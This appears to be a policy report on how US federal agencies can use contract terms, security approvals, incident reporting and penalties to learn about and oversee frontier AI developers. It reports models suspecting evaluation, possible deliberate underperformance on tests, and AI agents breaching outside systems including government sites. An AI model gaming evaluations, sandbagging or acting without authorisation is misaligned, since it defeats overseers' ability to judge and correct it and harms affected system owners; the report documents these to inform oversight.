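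Short testing windows are another problem. Results from an early version of a model may not hold for the version customers get, but testing a nearly finished model leaves the developer little time to act on the results before launch. If the developer retrains the model to fix a fault, the results may not apply to the released version. Testing both an early version and the final one would be better, but it would take more staff, and Tillipman thinks CAISI already lacks the resources it needs.

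Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one alignment test, which examines how a model chooses to behave, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation (UK AI Security Institute, 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). Good behaviour in the test is therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use, although the figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

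This problem affects capability tests less. A model that writes a working exploit has shown that it can write one, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. A low score is less conclusive because the model might have deliberately performed below its ability.

Records of real use may be better evidence of a model's behaviour than staged tests, because a model is less likely to identify ordinary work as a test. Reviewing a monthly sample of the agent records available under GSA's clause would be an inexpensive addition to automated tests.

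### Making testing a condition of purchase

In May 2026 the administration considered requiring the Pentagon to safety-test AI models deployed to federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The June order contains no such requirement, although NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued days later for defence and intelligence agencies, includes an instruction on testing. An agency can still require testing in its own contracts. When the agency chooses a supplier, the scoring factor described earlier would reward developers that allow tests. A contract term would keep that access open after the award.

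In the previous section's example, the agency switches from Model A to Model B on March 31 but does not learn until April 19 that Model B has weaker guardrails, because the developer ran that test late. Suppose the contract also requires the developer to give CAISI each new model, with and without safeguards, 30 days before federal staff start using it, and allows CAISI to report to the contracting officer. CAISI would receive Model B by March 1. If it compared the two models and reported on March 22, the agency would have nine days to ask for a fix or refuse the switch.

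The agency also needs the right to keep using Model A for a few months, since otherwise it could only accept Model B or stop using the assistant. It shouldn't ask for power to delay Model B's public release. A developer would resist that power much more strongly, because a delay would cost it sales to all its other customers. Such a power would also look like the preclearance that the order disclaims.

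The contract should let another qualified assessor do the testing if CAISI can't. It should also let CAISI share its findings with other agencies, so one test can serve every agency that buys the model. GSA could collect the results through its existing arrangement with CAISI, and small agencies then wouldn't need their own testers.

This condition still wouldn't cover Model C, which the developer doesn't sell. To cover it, the contract would have to require testing when the company's own researchers start using a model. Few developers would agree to that for one chatbot contract. The government could more realistically ask the developer to offer CAISI any model more capable than the one it supplies for testing, or explain in writing why it won't.

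Critics of the existing framework would probably object to any of these conditions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, has already called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". A testing condition would come closer to being one if every agency and major contractor adopted it, because a developer would then have to accept testing or lose all its federally linked business. If only one agency's contract included the condition, a developer that refused would lose one customer and could still release its model on schedule.

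## Security and incident-reporting terms

Testing a finished model shows almost nothing about how well its developer guards the weights, or about break-ins and misbehaving AI agents elsewhere in the company. Federal agencies have for years required suppliers to obtain security approvals and report incidents, and some of these requirements are stricter than GSA's AI clause. But they mostly apply to systems that hold government information, and developers usually train and store their models on other systems.

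### What existing approvals examine

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for government use. The cloud company draws an authorisation boundary around the servers, software and administrators' accounts that make up the service. An independent assessor then checks everything inside the boundary against a list of security controls, which under the traditional process number 323 for moderately sensitive data and 410 for highly sensitive data. After approval, the company sends agencies regular monitoring reports.

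The Pentagon adds its own ratings for cloud services, called impact levels. A service at Level 4 can hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 covers information classified up to secret. Higher levels require stricter separation from other customers and tighter limits on who may run the servers.

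A facility security clearance covers a whole company rather than a single service. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency looks at who owns the company, whether foreigners could influence it and whether its senior managers qualify for clearances. If the company will keep classified material on its premises, the agency inspects the premises too. Once cleared, the company must report certain events, including changes of ownership and suspicious approaches to cleared staff. Anthropic's 18 months of vetting therefore gave the government information about the company's ownership and management that no AI clause requires.

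The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks a defence contractor's own networks. At Level 2, the usual level for companies that handle controlled unclassified information, the contractor must meet 110 security requirements. The assessment covers the systems that process, store or transmit that information and the systems that protect them. Purchases made up entirely of off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt, so CMMC may not apply to many sales of frontier models.

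None of these approvals normally covers the place where a developer trains its models, because the government's information isn't there. This leaves a large gap in the protection of model weights. The copy that serves an agency sits inside a FedRAMP boundary whose defences an assessor has checked, but the developer keeps an identical copy on its research servers, along with saved versions from earlier in training. A thief needs only one copy and can choose the least protected. If the agency's copy runs on a cloud company's servers, the assessor examines the cloud company and may never visit the developer.

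An agency could ask for a short addition to the approval documents in which the developer lists every place it keeps full copies of the model's weights, states which of those places an independent assessor has checked, and says how many people can copy the files. An official would learn far more about weight security from this than from the FedRAMP certificate, and it wouldn't reveal anything about how the developer built the model.

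### How FedRAMP and CMMC became conditions of sale

OMB created FedRAMP in a December 2011 memorandum and told agencies to use it, but in 2019 GAO found that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP to approve cloud services. By then, though, cloud companies without FedRAMP approval had trouble selling to most large agencies, because those agencies asked for it in their solicitations. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022.

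By the end of 2017, the Pentagon's purchasing rules required contractors to meet the 110 requirements, but contractors largely vouched for their own compliance. In the defence policy act for fiscal 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to build a stronger scheme, which became CMMC. The Pentagon published a first version in 2020, simplified it in 2021 and began putting it into contracts on November 10, 2025, nearly six years after the act.

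On July 13, a Department of War (2026) notice suspended Phase II of the CMMC programme, which was due on November 10, 2026 and would have made independent assessments a general requirement for contracts involving the more sensitive information. The notice also announced a review meant to favour speed and lower the barriers for small and non-traditional businesses. Contractors must still assess themselves, and the Pentagon's chief information officer (DoD CIO) says their duty to protect the information hasn't changed. According to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a compliance vendor, the CIO gave an update on a CMMC task force in late August. Separately, GAO recommended that the Pentagon document the outside factors that could significantly affect the programme, and the Pentagon agreed.

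These histories suggest that a security scheme for AI would take five to ten years to become a firm condition of sale if it followed the same course. It might take less time, since CMMC was slow largely because it applies to tens of thousands of companies, many of them small, and there were few assessors. Fewer than ten companies train frontier models, and they can afford to comply. An agency could assess all of them in a year with a modest staff. The political risk is harder to avoid, since the Pentagon suspended CMMC's independent assessments only eight months after the scheme entered contracts.

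A scheme can also change companies' behaviour before it becomes binding. The law firm Freshfields expects AI security rules to follow the pattern of earlier defence cybersecurity rules, under which companies that invested early in compliance gained a competitive edge.

### Section 1513 of the FY2026 defence act

Congress has already ordered a scheme of this kind in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy law, which took effect on December 18, 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Pentagon to write a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it acquires. The Pentagon must then amend its purchasing rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework.

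The section's definitions cover more than any earlier approval. They include the AI system the Pentagon buys and all the components involved in developing it, such as the weights, source code, training data and details of the methods. On a plain reading, they would cover the research servers where the developer keeps its own copy of the weights. The section applies to any company with "a contract or other agreement" to develop, deploy, store or host such a system, so it also covers other transaction agreements, which most purchasing rules don't cover. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems.

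The definitions still leave gaps. The section covers only systems the Pentagon has acquired, so it excludes a more capable model that only the developer's researchers use. Such a model is arguably covered if it produced training data for the model the Pentagon bought, because that data is a component. A developer that sells only through a cloud company has no agreement with the Pentagon and may not be bound by the duty unless the cloud company passes it on. The list of insider threats mentions the Pentagon's workforce but not the developer's.

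Security standards also give officials information only if a company has to prove that it meets them. The framework must cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting, but the section leaves the Pentagon to decide what contractors would report and to whom.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. Congress required only a status update, due on June 16, 2026. The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary, doubt that the Pentagon will favor security. They quote Defense Secretary Hegseth's January strategy memo, which includes the phrase "speed wins", and suggest that Congress may have to press the Pentagon to weigh the two properly. Four weeks after the update was due, the Pentagon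 suspended Phase II of CMMC. Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to build the AI framework on existing schemes, including CMMC, so the suspension removes the most obvious way to check compliance.

Two other sections of the act could help. Section 1512 required a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI systems, to be submitted to Congress by August 31, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. The guidance won't bind developers unless an agency writes it into a contract, which a contracting officer could do without waiting for the section 1513 framework.

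### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Defence and intelligence buyers also have instructions from the president in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as NSPM-11 and dated June 5. It replaced a Biden memorandum that had made CAISI's predecessor the government's main contact for voluntary testing of frontier models. It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems, which OMB's main purchasing memo leaves out. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects NSPM-11's policies to become contract requirements.

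The memorandum's assurance policy requires agencies to test AI systems for security and proper functioning. The Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods for White House review. Standard methods would let agencies rely on each other's results. The methods apply to the systems agencies use, so they add little to what the Pentagon already learned by testing each new version of Claude.

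The most unusual instruction is that agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer has little such power on a classified network anyway, as Anthropic's case showed, but it can always switch off a product that runs on its own servers. To comply fully, an agency would need its own copy of the model on servers the developer can't control.

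This instruction does yield some information, because a developer that needs approval for every material change has to describe the change in advance, whether it makes the model better or worse. GSA's seven-day notice covers only changes for the worse, and it can arrive after the change. But the approval requirement covers only the deployed system, so an official would learn about an upgrade but not about the training run behind it.

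The memorandum also tells agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies. This also applies to subcontractors. Crowell & Moring interprets this instruction as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes that include testing and sharing threat intelligence, and must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

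The termination order gives the government no information, and it could make developers less candid. The memorandum requires AI systems to be steerable and controllable, so a developer that reports its model ignoring instructions gives the agency evidence that the model falls short. Several honest reports might look like a pattern. An agency that wants incident reports should therefore promise in the contract not to treat a good-faith report as grounds for termination.

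Officials could learn the most about a developer's security through voluntary partnerships. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form these with companies. The partnerships could include vetting staff, sharing intelligence about threats, simulating attacks and strengthening data centres. Officials who help a company vet its researchers and protect its data centres learn how secure its model weights are. Agencies could reward participation by making it an evaluation factor, as they could with CAISI testing.

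### What counts as an incident

An incident-reporting duty depends on what kind of event counts, whose system or data it must affect, and how long the company has to report it. Existing terms differ most in their deadlines, but whose system or data must be affected matters more for how much the government can learn about developers.

| Term | Event | System or data affected | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
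| FedRAMP's long-standing procedures | Suspected or confirmed security incident | The approved cloud service and the federal data in it | One hour after identifying it |
| The Pentagon's standard cyber clause, DFARS 252.204-7012 | Cyber incident | Contractor systems that hold sensitive defence information, or the information itself | 72 hours after discovery |
| GSA's AI clause | Material violation of the clause | The product and the government's data | 72 hours |

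The Pentagon's cyber clause gives officials the strongest rights once it applies. The contractor must keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and, if asked, give the Pentagon access to further information or equipment for forensic analysis. A developer that had to meet the same terms for its research servers would give the government reliable knowledge of its worst security failures.

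Suppose a developer discovers that intruders have copied a model's weights from its research servers. A federal agency uses the same model through an approved cloud service, which the intruders never touched. FedRAMP's one-hour reporting rule doesn't apply because nothing happened inside the cloud service's boundary. The Pentagon's clause doesn't apply because the servers held no defence information, and GSA's doesn't apply because the intruders took no government data. But the thieves can experiment on their copy until they find prompts that defeat its guardrails, then try those prompts on the agency's assistant.

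### Proposals for a wider duty

Several proposals in Congress would change this. The strongest is the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2. It would require an incident-reporting clause in every Pentagon contract for a frontier model, including existing contracts within 90 days of enactment. The clause would cover incidents involving any model the contractor develops or trains, whether or not the Pentagon uses it.

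The contractor would have 72 hours to report the theft or attempted theft of weights, foreign espionage, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior", which includes evading safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action, a marked increase in hacking ability and automated research toward more powerful AI. In the example above, a developer with a Pentagon contract would have to report the theft by noon on Saturday, March 13.

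Gillibrand's bill would give officials partial information on unreleased models, safety tests and internal use, and fairly full information on incidents. It wouldn't cover routine training runs or changes to a company's safety rules. What gets reported would also depend heavily on guidance the Pentagon would write, because developers would have to decide which behaviour is material. Reports would go to the contracting officer, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and several other military offices. CAISI would get them only if the defense secretary chose to include it.

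A second bill, from Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, would apply to companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet certain other conditions (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to the weights, and past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. Every 90 days they would certify that the information was still accurate and complete. The incident-reporting deadlines match those in Gillibrand's earlier bill.

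The regular disclosures would be especially useful because officials would know how a company protects its weights before anything went wrong. But the threshold needs a careful definition, because all four companies with 2025 Pentagon agreements would qualify on size if it is based on the agreements' ceilings, while none would qualify through those agreements if it is based on the money obligated at signing.

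The House has been more cautious. A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. An event counts as an incident if an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved guardrails or seriously degrades a mission, and near misses also count. The programme would cover only AI systems within the Pentagon, but it would protect contractors and subcontractors who report in good faith from punishment, and it would have to provide timely access to logs and model information. The law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) calls the programme the first of its kind but says many details are vague. The draft also calls for new models to be on Pentagon platforms within 30 days of public release, which would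 leave little time to study reports about them.

In June, Representative Ronny Jackson offered an amendment to the House bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), that would have the Pentagon write guidance on insider threats for AI contractors. The amendment states that contractors would not have to follow the guidance, so it would not require them to tell the Pentagon anything.

None of these proposals was law by mid-October. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its version of the fiscal 2027 act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* says Banks worked on language in the act that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats. Negotiators could therefore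 include a disclosure duty in the final text or settle for voluntary guidance.

### Three incidents from 2026

Three incidents from 2026 show how little the existing terms cover. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither the agents nor the target belonged to a federal system, so FedRAMP and the Pentagon's cyber clause would not have applied unless the agents had also reached protected data. GSA's clause was not yet in force, and the break-in would not have violated it anyway. The known terms of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement don't mention incidents, though the redacted parts may require the company to report them.

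Under Gillibrand's bill, OpenAI would have had seven days from discovery to report the agents' unauthorised action. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the break-in Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act.

In the second incident, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). No known US contract term required OpenAI to tell an American agency, even though federal staff use the company's models and an agent that enters one government's health portal might enter another's. Gillibrand's bill would probably have required a report here too, but its seven-day deadline runs from discovery,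 so the warning would have come early only if OpenAI had noticed the breach early.

The third case came closest to a federal system. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. This still triggered no known contract term, because the model was working for its developer and the affected sites were not part of a service that Anthropic was selling to the agencies. An agency would have had its own duty to report a security incident within the government, but only if it spotted the activity.

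Gillibrand's bill would have covered Anthropic only while the company had a Pentagon contract, and the Pentagon had spent much of the year removing Claude from its systems. When an agency cancels a developer's contracts, the developer's duty to report under them also ends. An agency could reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep reporting for a fixed period after a contract ends, perhaps two years, at least on models the agency has used.

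A civilian agency could write a term that would have covered all three incidents without waiting for Congress:

> The contractor shall notify the contracting officer and CAISI within 72 hours of discovering that a model it trained has entered or altered an outside computer system without permission, or that anyone has obtained the weights of such a model without permission. This applies whether or not the government uses the model. The contractor shall keep the relevant logs for one year.

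An agency could defend this as relevant to its purchase, because the developer's agents and safeguards are likely to resemble those in the product it is buying. The requirement to keep logs would let officials check the company's account later. Developers would probably accept the notice more readily than testing before release, since it takes little effort and can't delay a launch. They might object that a 72-hour deadline produces incomplete reports, but the agency could accept a short first notice and a fuller account after 30 days. The term should also require developers to monitor their agents' activity on outside systems, so that they detect the incidents they are supposed to report.

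## Checking compliance and penalising breaches

A developer's logs help officials only if they have the right to read them and someone who understands them. An agency can check what a developer tells it in five ways:

- **Attestation.** A senior person at the company signs a statement that it has done what the contract requires.
- **Documents on request.** The company sends reports or policies when the agency asks.
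- **Audit and access to records.** Officials examine the company's own files.
- **Tests by the agency.** Staff or software try out the product.
- **An outside assessor.** An independent specialist examines the company or its model and reports to the government.

An attestation can cover all seven information items at almost no cost, but the agency learns only what the signer chose to write. Tests give independent evidence, but only about the model tested. Checking a developer's claims about its training runs, its internal use of AI or the security of its weights requires examining records or visiting the company.

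### What each kind of purchase allows officials to check

| Way to check | Commercial product or schedule order | Custom FAR contract | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The solicitation can ask for one | The same | If the parties agree |
| Documents | Those that OMB's memos or GSA's clause cover, and more if the seller agrees | Whatever the contract lists | If the parties agree |
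| Audit and records | GAO may examine records directly related to most negotiated contracts above a modest size. GSA can check schedule vendors' billing | The same GAO right, plus the agency's own right to examine cost records when the price depends on them | GAO access for Pentagon prototype agreements above $5 million, except at companies with no recent agreement to government audits |
| Tests | Automated assessments under GSA's clause | Any test the contract describes | If the parties agree |
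| Outside assessor | FedRAMP for cloud services, otherwise if the seller agrees | If the contract requires one | If the parties agree |

Sellers of commercial products face lighter audits because federal audits exist mainly to check prices. The government needs to see a shipyard's books when it pays the shipyard its costs plus a fee. But when it buys something that thousands of companies also buy, Congress assumes that the market keeps the price fair and exempts the seller from certifying its costs. The exemption also attracts firms that would refuse to build a special accounting system for one customer. Market competition doesn't give buyers access to the findings of a seller's safety testers, though, so the usual reason for light audits doesn't apply to safety information.

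Even the fullest audit right, under a custom contract, lets an auditor examine labour hours and invoices but probably not the logs of a test on an unreleased model. An agency therefore has to write a right to see these records into the contract, and a developer is more likely to accept a narrow one. The contract could require the developer to keep the prompts, answers and scores behind each safety report for three years, and to let an assessor approved by CAISI examine them on ten days' notice. The assessor could compare the report with the logs without seeing the model's weights or source code. Checking a sample of reports would be enough to worry a dishonest company. If a developer sends twelve reports a year and one is false, an assessor who checks three at random has a one in four chance of picking the false one.

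The Pentagon has already found that signatures can be unreliable when nobody checks them. In 2019, when contractors still vouched for their own cybersecurity, an audit of nine of them found that they were missing many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. According to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker 2024), the Pentagon then created three levels of confidence in a supplier: low after a self-assessment, medium after officials had reviewed its security plan and interviewed it, and high after they had checked the plan on site. The paper reports estimated yearly costs of about $14,300 for a self-assessment under CMMC and $37,000 for an outside assessment. The difference matters to a small machine shop, but a frontier developer could easily pay many times as much for a harder assessment.

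GSA's AI clause relies mostly on contractors to report their own compliance. Apart from the automated assessments, the evidence is paperwork from the contractor and its subcontractors, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

### The secure-software attestation

The government's most ambitious recent use of attestations began after alleged Russian hackers got into federal agencies through the software company SolarWinds. In May 2021 President Biden ordered NIST to identify secure ways of developing software and OMB to make agencies require them. OMB's memorandum M-22-18, issued in September 2022, told agencies to use only software, including operating systems and cloud services, whose producers attested to following NIST's practices. A second memo in 2023, M-23-16, gave agencies more time. It also let them keep using software whose producer couldn't attest to every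 practice, if the producer submitted a plan for closing the gaps and the agency asked OMB for an extension.

CISA and OMB didn't release the common form until March 11, 2024, and producers could upload it a week later, according to CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts Now Live* (2024). That left agencies less than three months to collect forms for critical software by the June 8 deadline. The purchasing regulation wasn't going to be ready by then, so the Commerce Department (2024) told its staff to send every new technology purchase request through their information officers with an extra checklist.

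GAO counted 16 of the 2021 order's 17 requirements on software supply chains as fully complete by March 2024. But CISA, NIST and OMB were responsible for those requirements, and their job was largely to write guidance, so the count didn't measure whether the agencies buying the software had collected any forms.

The PBGC Office of Inspector General's *PBGC's Software Self-Attestation Efforts Need Improvement* (2025) examined how the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which insures private pensions, collected attestations from software producers. The agency had listed 75 pieces of critical software. Auditors found 26 attestations, 16 of them incomplete, and officials said attestations for 22 products were still outstanding. That leaves 27 products unaccounted for, although one form can cover several products. The auditors concluded that the agency didn't know how many of its critical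 products had attestations. The agency kept using software from two producers that had admitted they couldn't attest to every practice.

PBGC officials said that a small agency lacks the leverage to make software companies fill in the form properly. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pentagon officials hadn't consistently collected the attestations either, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD's FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025).

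In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to add verification. OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025) described new metrics for tracking agencies' progress. The next day the president signed an order, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), which stated that some suppliers promised to follow good practices but left well-known flaws unfixed. Under the order, a FAR clause would require producers to submit evidence with their forms. CISA would check every form for completeness and validate a sample against the evidence. The national cyber director would publish the results by company and could refer failures to the attorney general.

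President Trump's order of June 6, 2025 removed CISA's verification of attestations, according to Friedman's *Trump cyber EO cuts self-attestation requirements as work begins at NIST* (2025). The administration also dropped the plan to write the attestation form into the FAR, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On January 23, 2026, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), or M-26-05, rescinded both earlier memos, calling the process "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware, but each now sets its own assurance policy. An agency may keep using the form or write a contract term requiring a list of a product's software components. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) advises companies to be ready to provide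 such a list.

OMB's complaint about burden looks weak. Nick Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, told CyberScoop that the government had estimated the paperwork at three hours and 20 minutes, and that separate forms for each agency would take companies longer (*OMB rescinds 'burdensome' Biden-era secure software memo*). SAFECode, an industry group, didn't find the attestation especially burdensome, because almost any company with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements (Lipner, *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*). OMB had a better case in calling the process unproven. A form that almost any mature company can easily sign doesn't help an agency tell those companies apart, and the government cancelled the checks that might have shown whether the attestations were true.

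An attestation about AI safety would have the same weakness if the government again designed the form first and left verification for later. The first version should require the evidence and include the right to inspect it. A rule based on executive policy can also disappear quickly. M-22-18 lasted 40 months, and a two-page memo ended it without public comment. Withdrawing a memo doesn't by itself delete a term from a signed contract. An agency that wants a developer's duty to outlast a change of policy should therefore put the whole duty in the contract, rather than refer to a form that another office may stop collecting.

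### Whether buyers would notice a breach

Most penalties start with an official noticing a problem, and GAO's April 2026 study gives reason to doubt that many would. It reviewed 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, VA and GSA. These four agencies weren't prepared to share lessons about AI contract terms. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they don't represent all federal buying, but the four agencies are among the government's most experienced AI buyers.

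VA never put its tool for spotting signs of suicidal thinking into regular use, and retired it in 2023 because it added too little to justify its cost. Staff didn't document what they had learned, although VA had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a model for assessing storm damage had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but kept no record, and the agency renewed the service for another year.

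These agencies kept no record of what their own staff had learned about a product. They would be much more likely to miss a thin safety report on a model that none of their staff had seen. If one agency caught a developer leaving out a bad test result, the next agency to buy from that developer might not hear about it. Officials told GAO that each agency had to work out how to buy AI on its own, and that they wanted terms other agencies had already vetted. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons.

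CAISI, or an assessor it accepts, should read the developers' safety reports as well as test their models, because better record-keeping won't give a contracting officer the skill to judge a test of hacking ability.

### Remedies from mild to severe

The table describes the usual position under FAR contracts. Under an other transaction agreement, most of these remedies exist only if the parties write them in.

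| Remedy | What starts it | Who decides | What it costs the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended use | Under GSA's clause, the government can suspend a model at any time | The contracting officer | Staff lose the tool unless a second model is ready |
| Withheld payment | A missing or defective report or service | The contracting officer | Interest if the agency was wrong, and perhaps a formal claim |
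| Notice and cure | A failure serious enough to justify termination | The contracting officer | Usually at least ten more days with the problem |
| Termination | The government's convenience, or a failure the company hasn't fixed | The contracting officer | A move to another supplier, payment for work already done, and a lawsuit if the company disputes the cause |
| Poor performance record | A regular evaluation, normally once a year | Agency officials, after the company has commented | Staff time, and friction with a supplier the agency still uses |
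| False Claims Act liability | A knowing falsehood that matters to payment | The Justice Department or a whistleblower sues, and a court decides | Years of litigation, in which officials must explain what they knew |
| Suspension or debarment | Fraud, or a serious failure to perform | A senior official appointed for the purpose | Agencies across the government lose the supplier for new contracts, usually for up to three years |

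The severe remedies are poorly suited to a missing safety report. If one document is late, a contracting officer is unlikely to take away an assistant that thousands of staff rely on, and the developer knows this. Debarment is even less likely. Its legal purpose is to protect the government from irresponsible suppliers, so a company can often avoid it by replacing the people responsible and tightening its controls. Debarment is also separate from a supply-chain risk exclusion, which does not require the company to have broken a promise.

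Withholding payment is the most useful remedy when a developer fails to disclose, provided the contract ties money to the report. The Pentagon has long had a clause that lets a contracting officer hold back 10% of the contract price until the contractor delivers the technical data it owes. That would be $1 million on a $10 million order, enough to get a safety report finished, but only ten cents on a one-dollar order. Staff could keep using the product while the payment was withheld.

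An agency can also penalise a developer with little effort by recording poor performance. Other agencies generally consult these ratings for three years when they compare offers, so a developer that sends late reports to one agency could lose a close competition at another. This works only if the evaluator mentions the reports, which an agency can ensure by listing disclosure as a rated item when it signs the contract.

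### A false safety claim on a $10 million order

The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or a false statement material to such a claim. It applies to other transaction agreements as well as ordinary contracts. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't escape liability by keeping its sales staff from checking claims with the safety team. Violators owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, which the Justice Department set at $14,308 to $28,619 in July 2025.

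Suppose an agency orders an AI assistant for its staff for $10 million and pays in twelve monthly instalments. The solicitation gives credit for outside testing. The developer states in its offer that an independent laboratory tested the model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The laboratory had actually tested an earlier version, and a safety engineer had told the sales team so. The developer wins by one point. Because the developer won the order with a false statement, the government can treat all twelve invoices as false claims.

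The penalties come to between $171,696 and $343,428. The rest depends on how much the court thinks the government lost:

| What the court finds | Loss | Tripled | Total with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency would not have bought the assistant, which was worth nothing to it | $10 million | $30 million | $30.2–30.3 million |
| The assistant was worth $8 million without the test | $2 million | $6 million | $6.2–6.3 million |
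| The assistant worked as well as a tested one | Nothing | Nothing | $0.17–0.34 million |

The developer would argue for the last row, and reasonably so, since federal staff used the assistant for a year without trouble. If that argument succeeded, the developer would pay at most 3.4% of the order. An agency can strengthen its position by pricing the testing separately. If the order had included a $1 million line for test evidence, the government could point to a loss of at least $1 million, or $3 million after tripling. The Act barely matters at GSA's promotional prices, because tripling a one-dollar loss gives three dollars, and a single invoice would add a penalty of at most $28,619.

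The Act also helps the government discover the lie, because an employee who knows of it can sue on the government's behalf and receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. In the middle case, the safety engineer would receive roughly $0.9 million to $1.9 million. The engineer knew which version the laboratory had examined, which an outside tester could not easily have discovered. One federal judge in Florida held in 2024 that these private suits are unconstitutional, though other courts had upheld them.

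The Act also gives companies a reason to confess. If the developer reports the falsehood within 30 days of learning of it and before any investigation starts, and cooperates fully, the court can reduce the multiplier to two. That would save the developer $2 million in the middle case.

Checking compliance and penalising breaches both depend on developers making statements specific enough to be proved false. A developer that says it "aims to" test its models thoroughly has promised almost nothing. The contract should require the developer to name the assessor and give the date of the test and the exact version of the model.

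### Proving that the falsehood mattered

The government must also prove that the false statement was material, meaning that it could naturally have influenced the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this standard demanding. The government can't make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment, although the label counts as evidence. If officials knew that a company was breaking a requirement and paid anyway, that is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material.

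In the example, the agency's scoring sheet would largely settle the question, because the developer won by one point and the testing credit was worth more than that. The question is harder for a breach after award. If the developer never sent the seven-day notice that a model's guardrails had weakened, and kept sending invoices, the government would have to show that officials might have stopped paying had they known. The developer's lawyers would look for other suppliers whose late or missing notices the agency had tolerated. PBGC's records would help a software company in that position, because PBGC kept using critical products whose producers had sent no attestation or an incomplete one.

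The Energy Department has tried to establish in advance that compliance is material. Tillipman reports that the department's instructions on the White House's principles for unbiased AI treat compliance as "material" to a company's eligibility for award and payment, and warn that a breach may end the contract. Another agency could copy this wording for safety reports. Under *Escobar*, the wording would help the government's case but not decide it, and a court would still look at how the agency had behaved.

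An agency that uses such wording therefore has to enforce it even when the breach is small. Holding back part of a payment over one late report has little downside and creates a record that officials cared about the requirement. If the agency has to keep paying because staff need the tool, the contracting officer should write to the developer to object, demand the report and explain why payments are continuing.

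## The Anthropic dispute over contract terms

The Pentagon's harshest action against a frontier developer followed a refusal to accept a contract term, rather than a false statement or a late report. Anthropic refused the new term in early 2026. Within a week the president had told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon had excluded it from defence work. Two federal courts have since reviewed the government's actions and reached opposite results. The case is the clearest test so far of what happens when a developer refuses a federal buyer, although the term would not have given the government any information about what Anthropic was building.

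### What the Pentagon asked for

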